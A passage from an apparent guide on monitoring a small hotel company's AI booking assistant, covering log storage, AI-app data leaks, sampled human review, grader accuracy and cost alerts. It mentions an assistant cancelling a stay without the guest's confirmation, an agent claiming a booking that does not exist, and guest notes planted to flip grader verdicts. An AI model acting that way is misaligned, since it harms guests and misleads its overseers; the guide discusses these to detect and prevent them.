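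The colleague can now look for the fault, starting with the tool. If the model had requested a price look-up and the booking system had still cancelled the stay, the fault would be in the company's own code. Here the model requested a cancellation and the code carried it out. The colleague can then check version 7 of the document, which may contain an instruction meant for reception staff to cancel the old booking before quoting a fee. In that case, either the document is wrong or the search should not have returned it.

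If version 7 is harmless, the colleague compares version 12 of the prompt with version 11. Somebody may have shortened the prompt the day before and dropped the sentence that told the model to ask for confirmation. If version 12 still contains that sentence, the model requested the cancellation against its instructions.

Reading the records may not show whether the prompt or the model caused the mistake, but rerunning the request can help. A model's output varies from run to run, so one attempt proves little. Suppose the colleague disconnects the tool and sends the same request 20 times with each prompt. If version 12 leads to an attempted cancellation nine times and version 11 never does, the missing sentence is very probably the cause. If each version leads to two attempted cancellations, the model sometimes makes this mistake under either prompt. The test works only if the provider still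 offers the same model version, which it may not after four months.

An investigator would need the tool call's arguments to tell whether the tool or the model made the mistake, and the prompt version to tell whether the prompt or the model was at fault. Whichever part failed, the server also accepted a cancellation that the guest had never confirmed, so the repair should include a check for confirmation in ordinary code.

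### Storage and tools

Suppose an average conversation contains four messages from the guest, two of which need a tool. This requires four document searches, six model calls and two tool runs, or 12 steps. The complete request for one model call, including the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the earlier messages, might take up 20 kilobytes. Saving all six requests would take 120 kilobytes per conversation and about 6.2 gigabytes a year.

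Most of that is repetition. If the company saves each version of the prompt and documents once and stores only their identifiers with each conversation, a conversation takes up about 10 kilobytes and a year of conversations takes up half a gigabyte. At an assumed €0.20 per gigabyte per month, even storing the full text every time costs only €1.25 a month once a full year has accumulated, too little to be a reason for keeping either less or more.

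The company can write these records to a table in its existing database, or send them to a tracing tool, which displays the steps of each conversation and adds up the costs. PostHog lists several free options: its own service for up to 100,000 events a month, Datadog's for up to 40,000 steps (which Datadog calls spans), and Langfuse for companies that run it on their own server.

The hotel assistant makes about 26,000 model calls a month, which fits within both Datadog's and PostHog's allowances. If a monitoring tool also counts every search and tool run, the total is 52,000, which exceeds Datadog's allowance. With twice as many guests, that total would exceed PostHog's too. Running Langfuse would cost €720 a year, assuming €20 a month for a server and one hour of updates a month at €40.

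PostHog advises against building your own tracing system, on the grounds that a team would spend a month on something half as good. That is plausible for a system with charts, search and automatic scoring, but a table with eleven columns would take perhaps a day. In the same guide, PostHog tells small teams to postpone automatic scoring, prompt experiments and prompt management. That advice deserves more trust, because PostHog sells all of those too.

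The guide's advice on privacy is harder to defend. It recommends recording every input and output in full from the first day, but doesn't recommend masking personal data until the last of its three stages, when a company is "scaling" and selling to large customers. It also says that longer retention and storage in the EU are often available only on paid plans, so a European hotel company on a free plan could be sending its guests' conversations outside the EU.

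A plain table seems the better choice for the hotel assistant, which has few tools and short conversations. The company decides where the data is stored and when to delete it, and no additional firm holds a copy. A tracing tool becomes worthwhile when one answer involves dozens of steps, because that many steps are hard to follow in rows of text.

### The case against keeping conversations

A company can't leak a transcript it never saved. With six disputes a year among 52,000 conversations, only about one record in 8,700 ever helps settle anything. The rest put people at risk without benefiting them. A hotel's transcripts may reveal when a family's home will be empty, what illness makes a guest ask for a ground-floor room, or where somebody hiding from a violent partner will sleep next week. If a stranger copies the transcripts, the hotel can't undo the leak.

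A simple mistake can expose stored conversations, as it did at Bondu, a startup that makes a talking plush toy for children. In January 2026 two researchers found a web page with a Google login button. They expected a portal for parents, but the login led to the company's administration console, which admitted anyone with a Google account (Thacker, 2026, *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*). The console displayed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and transcripts of their conversations with the toy. According to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), there were about 50,000 transcripts, and only those deleted by hand were missing. A second fault let the researchers retrieve any child's profile by guessing its number.

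Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had a similar weakness on a much larger scale. Its developer, Codeway, is not a small company (the app claims more than 50 million users), but it stored data in Firebase, a Google service that many small developers use. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that anyone could easily register as an authenticated user and read the stored data. A researcher known as Harry found 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including questions about suicide. The scale is uncertain, because a machine-written incident entry, OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), gives 406 million records and 18 million users.

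Other companies had left out the login altogether:

- Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps, left a database of user logs open to the internet. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes 116 gigabytes of prompts and login tokens, with which a stranger could have taken over accounts.
- Two companion apps from a Hong Kong company, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, exposed the server that delivered their messages. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) puts the number of users at over 400,000, and Fox News counts more than 43 million messages.
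- The AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files in a storage bucket, among them more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

Sears Home Services is a large business, but its assistant, much like the hotel's, answered customers and managed appointments. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding 3.7 million of its records without a password or encryption. Security Magazine's *3.7M Records Exposed, Many Belonging to Sears Home Services* (2026) reports that one file held 54,359 complete chats.

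Outside researchers discovered all six of these leaks. This is partly because researchers, unlike thieves, publish what they find, but it still suggests a company shouldn't count on noticing its own leak.

Leaks are clearly common enough for a small company to include in the calculation. *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that Harry's scan found the Firebase fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) covers apps built with Lovable, a service for creating software without writing code, and reports that about 4,000 of 159,041, or 2.5 per cent, exposed private data. Many Lovable apps probably hold little worth leaking, which would lower the figure. Neither number is an annual risk for a hotel assistant.

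A company may also keep transcripts without meaning to. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15574* describes a flaw that made one component for running language models write every full chat and login token to permanent logs. Suppliers also hold copies. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, November 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed some conversations with Notion's assistant.

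The security researcher HD Moore tested suppliers by sending them about two million prompts, each with its own fake secret, and waiting to see who used the secrets. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moore found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, none of which knew. Several resellers of model access could read and keep customers' prompts. One Chinese laboratory opened the secret links in about two-thirds of the requests that Moore had marked as not to be collected or retained. Deleting its own table every night gives the hotel company no control over copies held by suppliers, so it should choose a direct contract with a provider over a chain of cheap resellers.

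### Keeping less, and guarding it better

Restricting access is the strongest response to these problems, because missing or faulty access controls caused the leaks. The database should accept connections only from the company's own server, and only two named people should be able to open transcripts. A colleague can then try to open the administration page from a private browser window, first with no login and then with a personal Google account. This test takes ten minutes and would have exposed Bondu's main fault.

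Encryption is also useful, and Fowler says he moves on when he comes across encrypted files. It wouldn't have helped Bondu, whose console showed readable transcripts to whoever logged in.

Restricting access to the records preserves almost all the evidence, but it can cause delay. If both colleagues with access are on holiday, a dispute has to wait. At Bondu the whole team shared the customer support work, so everybody could read the children's conversations. The company logged who opened the console, so after the researchers' report it could check that nobody else had opened it.

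Redaction removes details before storage. Software can replace card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses with labels, and the hotel company loses little because it seldom needs these details to settle a dispute. But if every booking number is replaced with the same label, nobody can see that the guest wrote 4471 and the model requested 4417. Giving each booking number its own consistent code preserves the comparison. No filter catches everything, and one that looks for numbers and email addresses will miss a sentence about a guest's divorce.

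For text that is too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a hash, a short code calculated from the text, along with the time, user and model. If the guest sends in the exact wording of a reply, the company can calculate its hash and check it against the stored one. The company can't recover the reply from the hash, and changing even a comma breaks the match. A company that stored only hashes could check a guest's evidence, but it would have no copy of the conversation to use as its own evidence or for staff to read.

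Short retention reduces the number of conversations that one theft can take, but it is much less effective if the database stays unprotected. Vyro AI kept only two to seven days of logs, but search engines that list unprotected devices had found its database by mid-February 2025, and it stayed open for months. Anyone who came back every few days could have collected the logs for the entire period.

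A short retention limit also deletes evidence before a hotel needs it, because guests often book months ahead. The woman with the July booking complained four months after her chat. Air Canada's chatbot told its customer that he had 90 days to apply for the reduced fare. If a conversation concerns a booking or a fee, the company should therefore start the retention period at the end of the stay. It can recognise those conversations by their tool calls and the documents the search returned.

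The table compares four rules, using the earlier estimate that a complete record saves €486 a year in disputes. The other assumptions are that one dispute in three arises within 30 days and two in three within 90, that a leak costs €1 per stored conversation, and that the chance of a leak is 2.5 per cent a year, a figure based very loosely on the Lovable scan. The last row is also based on the assumption that three conversations in ten concern a booking or a fee and that the company keeps those for 26 weeks on average.

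| What the company keeps | Conversations stored | Saved in disputes per year | Expected leak loss per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for a year | 52,000 | €486 | €1,300 | −€814 |
| Everything for 90 days | 12,800 | €324 | €321 | €3 |
| Everything for 30 days | 4,300 | €162 | €107 | €55 |
| Everything for 30 days, bookings and fees until 60 days after the stay | 10,800 | €486 | €270 | €216 |

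The euro amounts are guesses, and a real leak would have fixed costs even if it involved only a few guests. But the year-long archive is the worst option unless the chance of a leak is below about 0.7 per cent, so keeping everything in case it is needed is a poor default. Any retention period required by law overrides these calculations.

Some companies might go further and keep only flagged conversations in full from the start, meaning those with an error, a complaint or a changed booking. This protects guests best but loses the most evidence, because silent failures aren't flagged. In the earlier example, about 100 guests a week read the wrong cancellation rule. A company without the unflagged transcripts can't tell which guests those were, so it has to write to all 1,000 or to none of them.

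Waiting before deleting conversations solves most of this problem. The company keeps every conversation for 30 days, which is plenty of time for someone who reads a sample each week. It then deletes the text of unflagged conversations but keeps their times, versions, document identifiers, error codes and costs. It can still use these records to count how many answers relied on an outdated document, but not to see what those answers said.

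### What records catch on their own

Keeping records is not enough to detect any of the eight failures in the hotel assistant's table. An outage leaves an error in the log, but nobody notices until someone checks the log or a guest calls. Requests made with a stolen API key don't appear in the log at all, because the thief sends them straight to the provider, bypassing the company's server.

Records of conversations are useful after someone has noticed a problem. In the formula for the value of a practice, they mostly raise *e*, the share of the loss that the company can still prevent. The company can use them to list the bookings to restore after a damaging action, or the guests to warn after a wrong answer. If the search step has given one guest's booking to another, the company can use the document identifiers to find out whose it was and who received it.

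Set-up would take the hotel company roughly eight hours, which costs €320 at €40 an hour: four hours to record the eleven fields, two for masking, one for automatic deletion, and one to restrict access and test it. After that, somebody spends five minutes a week checking that the newest trace has no empty fields and that the oldest text has been deleted. Six disputes a year at half an hour each bring the average to eight or nine minutes a week, or about €293 a year. That is €77 more than the €216 in the last row of the table, so disputes alone don't quite justify the work. The weekly check from the earlier example, valued at €2,430 a year, does justify it, because that check can't be done without records.

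## Reading a sample of conversations

In a sampled review, a person reads a chosen portion of real conversations on a fixed schedule. The weekly check that was worth €2,430 a year in the earlier example is a sampled review. It requires stored conversations, including their tool calls, and a reader who knows how the hotels work.

When a team tests its assistant before launch, it writes the questions itself, so it mostly finds failures it has already thought of. Sampled review can reveal other failures because the questions come from guests. Automated grading uses a language model or a fixed rule, instead of a human reader, to score conversations against written criteria. A grader can score all 1,000 conversations in a week, but it mainly detects problems the criteria name, while a person can also notice problems nobody thought to include.

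### From notes to repairs

The best-known procedure comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt it from qualitative research. For the hotel assistant it would run like this:

1. Draw 50 of the week's conversations at random. The latest 50 won't do, because they may all come from one busy evening.
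2. Read each conversation and write a short note on the first thing that went wrong, if anything did.
3. Sort the notes into groups of similar failures.
4. Count each group.
5. Fix the largest group, then start again with a fresh sample.

Noting only the first failure in each conversation saves time, because later ones often follow from it. If the assistant looks up the wrong month, it will probably also quote the wrong price and offer a room that is taken. In *AI Evals*, an FAQ on hamel.dev, Husain advises reviewers not to look for causes at this stage and to note problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing link. A detailed checklist should come later, because reviewers who work through one overlook whatever isn't on it, and their idea of a good answer changes as they read.

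A transcript alone can be misleading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says a flight is booked when the database may contain no reservation. The person reading the hotel company's chats should therefore keep the booking system open to check the agent's claims.

Suppose 12 of the 50 conversations get a note. In five, the assistant quotes last year's cancellation rules. In three, it ignores the guest's second question, in two it leaves out the link to the changed booking, and in one it replies in the wrong language. In the last, it cancels a stay when the guest only asked about the fee. The outdated rules are the most common problem, but the wrongly cancelled stay can do more harm than the other 11 together, so the company should consider the harm each group can do as well as its size.

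The counts are also rough, since five cases in 50 conversations is consistent with a true rate from about 4 to 21 per cent. If the company corrects the cancellation page and finds only two cases the next week, the correction may still have failed, because a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer cases in about one week in nine even if the rate were still 10 per cent. Asking the assistant the five guests' questions again is a better test.

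Advice on how much to read varies. Husain recommends annotating at least 30 conversations alone before letting a model suggest failures, because its guesses can bias the reader. He recommends continuing to about 100, or further if new kinds of failure keep appearing. After that, he suggests reading 100 or more new conversations every two to four weeks, 10 to 20 in the weeks between, and spending half an hour on 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change. PostHog recommends half an hour a week in one part of its guide and 10 to 20 outputs a day in another. Anthropic recommends a weekly sample without giving a number, and warns of tired reviewers and uneven coverage. None of them publishes measurements to support these amounts, so the amounts are best treated as rules of thumb.

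### What 50 random conversations can reveal

If a failure affects a share *p* of conversations, a random conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and *n* random conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of conversations with the failure | 20 read | 50 read | 200 read | Number to read for a 95% chance |
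|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 2,995 |

A sample of 50 conversations would almost certainly include the wrong cancellation rule that appeared in one answer in ten. But if 5.8 per cent of conversations were faulty, a sample of 50 would still miss all of them one time in twenty. A reader who finds no faults can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 6 per cent, which is 60 guests a week for the hotel assistant. Dividing three by the number of conversations read gives nearly the same limit.

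The figures in the table are also right only if the reader notices every failure, and readers miss some. For *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently annotate 80 transcripts from an assistant that takes food and drink orders. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, including eight of those 15, so the second reader caught about half of what the first did. If a reader notices half of the failures, the chance of catching a failure that affects 5 per cent of conversations in a sample of 50 falls from 92 to 72 per cent.

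Husain prefers to have a single expert judge quality, so that every conversation is held to the same standard. That seems right for a company of five, but having a colleague occasionally reread ten of the same conversations would show how much the expert misses.

Reading a random sample finds failures in proportion to how often they happen, regardless of how much harm they do. At 1,000 conversations a week, a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 affects about one hotel guest a week. Someone who reads 50 conversations a week would take 20 weeks on average to find it, and by then it would have affected about 20 guests. The company can accept that delay if the fault is a curt reply, but not if it is a cancelled family holiday.

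### Choosing some conversations on purpose

The remedy is to read some conversations because they look suspicious. Four kinds are easy to find in the hotel company's records:

- complaints, where the guest has already noticed something;
- refusals, which may be mistakes or may show that somebody is attempting misuse;
- long conversations, since a guest who gets nowhere keeps writing, and so does one who is haggling, like the British shop's customer;
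- tool errors, after which the model may guess at a price or a date.

Suppose the assistant wrongly cancels one booking a week, and half of these mistakes occur in the 40 conversations a week that contain a tool error. Reading 20 of those 40 gives a 25 per cent chance of seeing that week's mistake, compared with 2 per cent for reading 20 chosen at random from all the week's conversations.

None of these signals is fully reliable. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, point out that complaints miss what users don't report, and that an unusually long conversation may be good. They recommend including some random conversations in every batch to catch failures that no current signal describes. The random conversations and those chosen by a signal need separate counts, because finding a fault in six of 15 long conversations doesn't mean that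 40 per cent of all conversations contain one.

### How automated graders help

Ordinary code can do some of the grading, such as checking whether a guest confirmed before each cancellation or whether the price in the reply matches the one the tool returned. Once written and tested, these checks cost almost nothing to run and need no human judgement. Anthropic, PostHog and Husain all recommend using code wherever a rule can settle the matter. A language model can give a pass or fail on questions such as "Did the assistant promise anything that the hotel's rules don't support?"

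The quality of a grader depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of bad conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good ones it passes. Suppose ten of 1,000 conversations are bad, and a grader has 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. It will flag eight of the bad conversations and about 50 of the 990 good ones. Only 14 per cent of the flags are right, but somebody who reads those 58 or so conversations will see eight bad ones, compared with an average of 0.6 in 58 conversations chosen at random.

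*EviSearch* (2026) shows a smaller gain of this kind outside chat assistants. Its software extracts data from clinical trials and sends doubtful entries, 15.6 per cent of the total, to a human reviewer. Correcting these entries raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 per cent, while reviewing the same number at random raised it only to 93.0 per cent. However, the doubtful entries contained 40 per cent of the errors, so most errors were in entries that the software did not send for review.

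### How accurate graders are

Models differ widely in how accurately they grade answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested graders on JudgeBench, where they pick the better of two answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94.7 per cent of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 70.1 per cent. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a human and a grader agreed on 74 of 80 such comparisons.

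A hotel company has a different task, because it has only one answer to each question and most of its answers are fine. This makes overall agreement nearly useless as a measure of a grader. If ten of 1,000 conversations are bad, a grader that passes all 1,000 agrees with a perfect reader 99 per cent of the time but misses all ten bad ones.

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the hotel's case. In it, graders assessed single steps in recordings of AI agents at work. When Claude Opus 5 could see the whole recording, including the tool calls, it flagged 22 of 30 wrong steps and two of 30 correct ones. If those rates held for whole conversations, it would flag about 73 of the hotel's 1,000, seven of them bad. The rates of 80 and 95 per cent are therefore slightly optimistic, though 30 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

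The researchers' software initially left out every tool call when it converted the recordings to text, so 53 of the 60 steps looked blank. When the text ended at the step in question, Opus 5 flagged two of the 30 wrong steps, compared with 20 after they restored the calls. It mostly declined to judge the blank steps. A GPT-5.6 model was less cautious, and flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were wrong and 13 of the 27 that were right. The graders' verdicts did not show that anything was missing, but reading a few of the exact texts that the grader receives would have shown it in minutes.

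In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk that handles refunds, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. A fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61 per cent of the faulty runs, but also 33 per cent of the clean ones. Two-thirds of the faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the reply unchanged, so the model could not have detected them. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these hidden faults and flagged none of the clean runs. A smaller model flagged 99 per cent of the faulty runs, but also every clean one.

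The model that did so well on hidden steps flagged only nine of the 50 promises that Mohammadi had invented and added to the replies, and eight of those nine were the same sentence. A hotel company needs its grader to catch invented promises. A stronger model would probably do better, but the result suggests using a separate grader for them. Husain also recommends a separate grader for each type of failure.

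The grading criteria matter as much as the model. Zhang and colleagues' ordering assistant had a built-in grader with three categories, which were brand voice, personalisation and understanding of the customer's intent. Human readers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as losing track of the cart or ignoring an allergy, fitted none of these categories. In one set of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic check meant to stop bad versions flagged nothing.

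Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the grader filed 113 of those under brand voice. The automatic check did not use the grader's scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Nobody acted on the notes, so the grader gave only the appearance of monitoring, although its reading was often good. This was one company's product, and the conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult cases, so the catch rate might have been better on real traffic.

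Guests can also try to influence the grader. Subramanian took wrong answers and added a note addressed to the grader. The note reversed at most 2.3 per cent of the correct verdicts by Claude and GPT-5.6, but between 16.7 and 49.0 per cent of those by nine "decision models", cheap graders that return a probability without writing any text. The company should try a few such notes on a cheap grader before letting it read what guests write.

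### Checking a grader against people

To measure a grader's two rates, someone has to label conversations by hand and compare those labels with the grader's. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. Some can go into the grader's instructions, some are used to improve it, and 40 to 45 per cent are set aside for a final test. They recommend 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad examples in each of the improvement and test sets.

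Building two sets with 30 to 50 bad examples each is impractical for a rare failure. If one conversation in 100 is bad, someone has to read 6,000 to 10,000 random conversations to find the 60 to 100 examples needed. At 50 conversations a week, that takes more than two years.

Mohammadi's method is a quicker way to test the grader. The company can take 30 good conversations, add one false promise to a copy of each, and check whether the grader flags the copies and passes the originals. Invented faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but a grader that fails this test isn't worth running.

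Small tests leave wide margins of error. A grader that catches 32 of 40 bad examples may have a true sensitivity of about 65 to 90 per cent. Mohammadi's result of no false alarms in 100 clean runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent, which would be about 36 false alarms a week at the hotel company. Adding a second grader can't replace the human labels. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that models from the same family shared biases when locating the step where an agent went wrong, so their agreement made them look more reliable than they were.

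The share of conversations that a grader flags is not the share that are bad. In the example, the grader flags 5.75 per cent when only 1 per cent are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for this with the measured sensitivity and specificity. The standard correction is

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

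which gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, or 1 per cent. But if the company had estimated specificity at 94 per cent, one point too low, the formula would return a negative number. For rare failures a small company can't measure specificity precisely enough to use it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, adds that when two models share one set of labels, the corrected comparison can even point in the wrong direction. A grader tuned on the old model's answers is therefore a poor judge of whether the new one is better.

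### Should a small team skip automated grading?

PostHog advises teams to postpone automated grading until they have a few hundred generations a day. It argues that scores mean little at low traffic, that the team doesn't yet know what a good answer looks like, and that half an hour of reading at random catches more than any rubric. The hotel assistant is a borderline case, with about 140 conversations a day but 570 replies.

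The ordering assistant supports the argument that teams may not know what to look for. Its makers chose three categories and missed half of the recurring problems. The work that a language-model grader requires is another reason to read conversations. Husain estimates that a grader needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, and he would build one only for failures that persist after the team has improved the prompt.

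However, graders have become cheap to run. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $10 to $50 per 1,000 items, compared with over $1,000 for human review. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that grades all of an internal agent's daily work with small models on its own machines, although it has no labels to show how accurate the grades are. PostHog offers no data for its claim that reading beats any rubric, and the arithmetic counts against it for a known failure that affects 1 per cent of conversations.

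The disagreement largely disappears once we separate two uses of a grader. Reporting a quality score requires reliable labels, and a small company should skip it. The labels can be much less reliable if the grader only helps choose which conversations to read, because a person then checks every flag that matters. The company only has to confirm that flagged conversations contain more failures than random ones, which it can do by reading both for a few weeks. If they don't, it has lost some reading time and can switch the grader off. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a similar system for hospitals, where automatic graders screen everything and people review the flagged cases. The hotel company should also keep reading random conversations, since nobody would otherwise see what the grader misses.

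PostHog is right about the first month but probably wrong about later months. The company should start by reading conversations, then write a grader for one or two recurring failures that the reading has confirmed.

### Weekly hours for the hotel assistant

Husain's pace of 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour is 36 to 90 seconds each. A hotel conversation has several replies, so 72 seconds is a reasonable guess. For the first four weeks, one colleague reads 50 random conversations a week, which takes an hour, and spends another 15 minutes grouping the notes. By then the company has read 200 conversations and has very probably seen every failure that affects more than a few per cent of guests.

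From the fifth week, an hour is enough: 30 minutes for 25 random conversations, 18 minutes for 15 suspicious ones and 12 minutes for the notes. If the wrong cancellation rule appears in one conversation in ten, the random sample has a 93 per cent chance of including it in the first week. A reader who notices only half of the failures has a 72 per cent chance of catching it that week. Both figures are higher than the 60 per cent (s = 0.6) assumed in the estimate of €2,430 a year, so the hour is worth its cost for common faults.

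If a fault affects 1 per cent of conversations, such a reader has only a 12 per cent chance each week of finding it in the random part of the sample. The averted loss falls to about €490 a year, far below the €2,080 that the hour costs. If the 15 suspicious conversations are drawn at random from the 58 that a grader flags, the chance rises to about 67 per cent and the averted loss to about €2,700. Both figures depend on the grader achieving 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity.

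Writing the grader and testing it on altered conversations might take four hours and cost €160. At Commey's prices, grading all 52,000 conversations would cost $520 to $2,600 a year. Grading only the three in ten that concern a booking or a fee, where a wrong answer costs a guest money, would cost $156 to $780.

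## Automatic alerts and spending limits

A colleague who reads conversations once a week can catch a wrong cancellation rule in time to warn most of the guests who saw it. But a stolen API key can cost the company tens of thousands of euros in one night. For failures this fast, the company needs software that calls someone immediately or stops the damage automatically.

An alert is an automatic message sent when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A hard limit automatically stops further use once a cap is reached. An alert helps only if someone notices it and has the access needed to respond. A hard limit works even when nobody is available, but it can also block legitimate users.

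Automatic alerts and spending limits both depend on anomalies, which are measurements far from their usual values, but an anomaly is not the same as a failure. A wedding party can triple the number of chats when nothing is wrong, and a false answer about cancellation fees may leave every measurement normal.

### What a small team can watch

The hotel company can calculate nearly all of the quantities below from records it already keeps. The thresholds assume that the assistant normally costs €150 a month, or about €5 a day, and cancels two bookings an hour.

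| Quantity | Possible rule | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Alert at three failed conversations in an hour, or six in a day | An outage or a broken tool |
| Response time | Alert if five of the last ten replies took over 20 seconds | A slow provider or document search |
| Cost | Alert at €10 in a day | A loop, or a script using the chat window |
| Messages per guest | Stop at 30 in a day | Haggling or automated use |
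| Tool calls | Stop after eight cancellations in an hour | A loop that cancels bookings |
| Blocked outputs | Alert at five in a day | Attempted misuse, or a faulty filter |

Blocked outputs are replies or actions that the company's own code refused to pass on.

The rule for cancellations has to be a hard limit, because a loop could cancel dozens of bookings before anyone read an alert. After the eighth cancellation in an hour, the server holds any further ones until a colleague approves them. If genuine cancellations arrive at random, they will exceed this limit during busy hours less than once a year.

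An error count misses some outages. If the chat window breaks in the guest's browser, no requests reach the server, so it records no errors. The company also needs an alert for silence, such as 30 minutes without a conversation during busy hours. At a steady average of 20 conversations an hour, a gap that long would occur by chance two or three times a year, and quiet afternoons will make it more common. The check should run on a separate machine, because otherwise an outage could disable both the assistant and the alert.

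### Thresholds for 20 conversations an hour

Microsoft's monitor raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of calls fail within an hour. The example incident that Chen and colleagues reproduce lists the failures by cause, including six from expired login credentials, and links to a troubleshooting guide. A small team should copy this format but not the 4 per cent threshold.

Suppose that 1 per cent of requests normally fail, independently of each other. A service with 20,000 requests an hour expects about 200 errors and would need more than 800 to exceed 4 per cent, which practically never happens by chance. The hotel assistant handles 20 conversations an hour. If the company counts each conversation as one request, a single error is already 5 per cent. The chance of at least one error in an hour is

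1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.182

so the alert would fire in about 18 per cent of hours with nothing unusual going on. The chance of three or more errors is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ = 0.001

or one hour in a thousand. (There are 190 ways to choose two conversations out of 20.)

| Alert rule | False alarms in a year of 2,600 busy hours | Chance of firing within the hour if 20% of conversations fail |
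|---|---|---|
| One error, which exceeds 4% | 473 | 99% |
| Two errors | 44 | 93% |
| Three errors | 2.6 | 79% |

At 15 minutes each, 473 false alarms would take 118 hours a year, or more than two of the team's three hours every week. With one real fault a month, more than 97 per cent of the alerts would be false, compared with 11 per cent for Microsoft's generative AI monitors. Colleagues would soon stop opening the alerts and would then miss the real faults too.

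Requiring three errors makes the alert less sensitive to small changes. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the rule has only an 8 per cent chance of firing in any hour. A second alert that fires at six errors in a day helps catch such increases. With about 143 conversations a day, it would fire by chance roughly once a year, but at a failure rate of 5 per cent it would have about a 72 per cent chance of firing on the first day. In a complete outage, the hourly rule fires after three conversations, or about nine minutes.

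Real errors often come in clusters because a brief fault at the provider can affect several guests at once, so the alerts will fire somewhat more often than the table shows. The company should count its errors for a few weeks before settling on a threshold.

### What stolen keys have cost

*Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* describes a team whose two alerts both worked as designed. For more than a year, the team had used its Google project only to let users log in. It then added a feature that generates a short piece of web text from a prompt, and enabled the service that connects such apps to Google's Gemini models. Any visitor could find the project's key in the website's code, and nothing prevented them from using it for Gemini.

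Automated requests began shortly afterwards, during the night. The team had set a budget alert at €80 and a second alert for unusual costs. At the attack's average rate of about €69 a minute, spending would have passed €80 in just over a minute, but both alerts arrived a few hours late. By the time the team reacted, costs had reached about €28,000. The team stopped the requests by disabling Gemini and replacing the keys, but Google's cost reports were delayed, and the final bill was more than €54,000.

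Google classified the charges as valid because the requests came from the team's own project, and refused to adjust them. After the developer described the case on Google's forum, an employee offered to look into it. Two weeks after emailing the details, the developer was still asking for an answer, and the thread records no refund.

The three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month lost even more. They were billed $82,314 for 48 hours, which equals 38 years of normal use. According to Techzine, they deleted the key and disabled Gemini when they discovered the problem. Google cited the principle of shared responsibility, under which customers must protect their own keys. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Neither article gives a final outcome.

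Some victims get their money back. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes Danan, whose card was charged $10,138 within minutes, mostly for video and images, despite spending caps he said he had set. Google first told him it had found no evidence of fraud but, according to a later update, reimbursed him and the other victim named in the article. An Indian education startup had 75 per cent of an $80,000 bill waived, but the remaining $20,000 was about 100 times its normal monthly spending. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer who had bought Google's services through a reseller was still waiting when the reseller demanded payment in instalments. These cases include only victims who went public, so they don't show how often Google gives refunds, but a small company can't rely on getting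 one.

### Why the company's own logs and rate limits miss the theft

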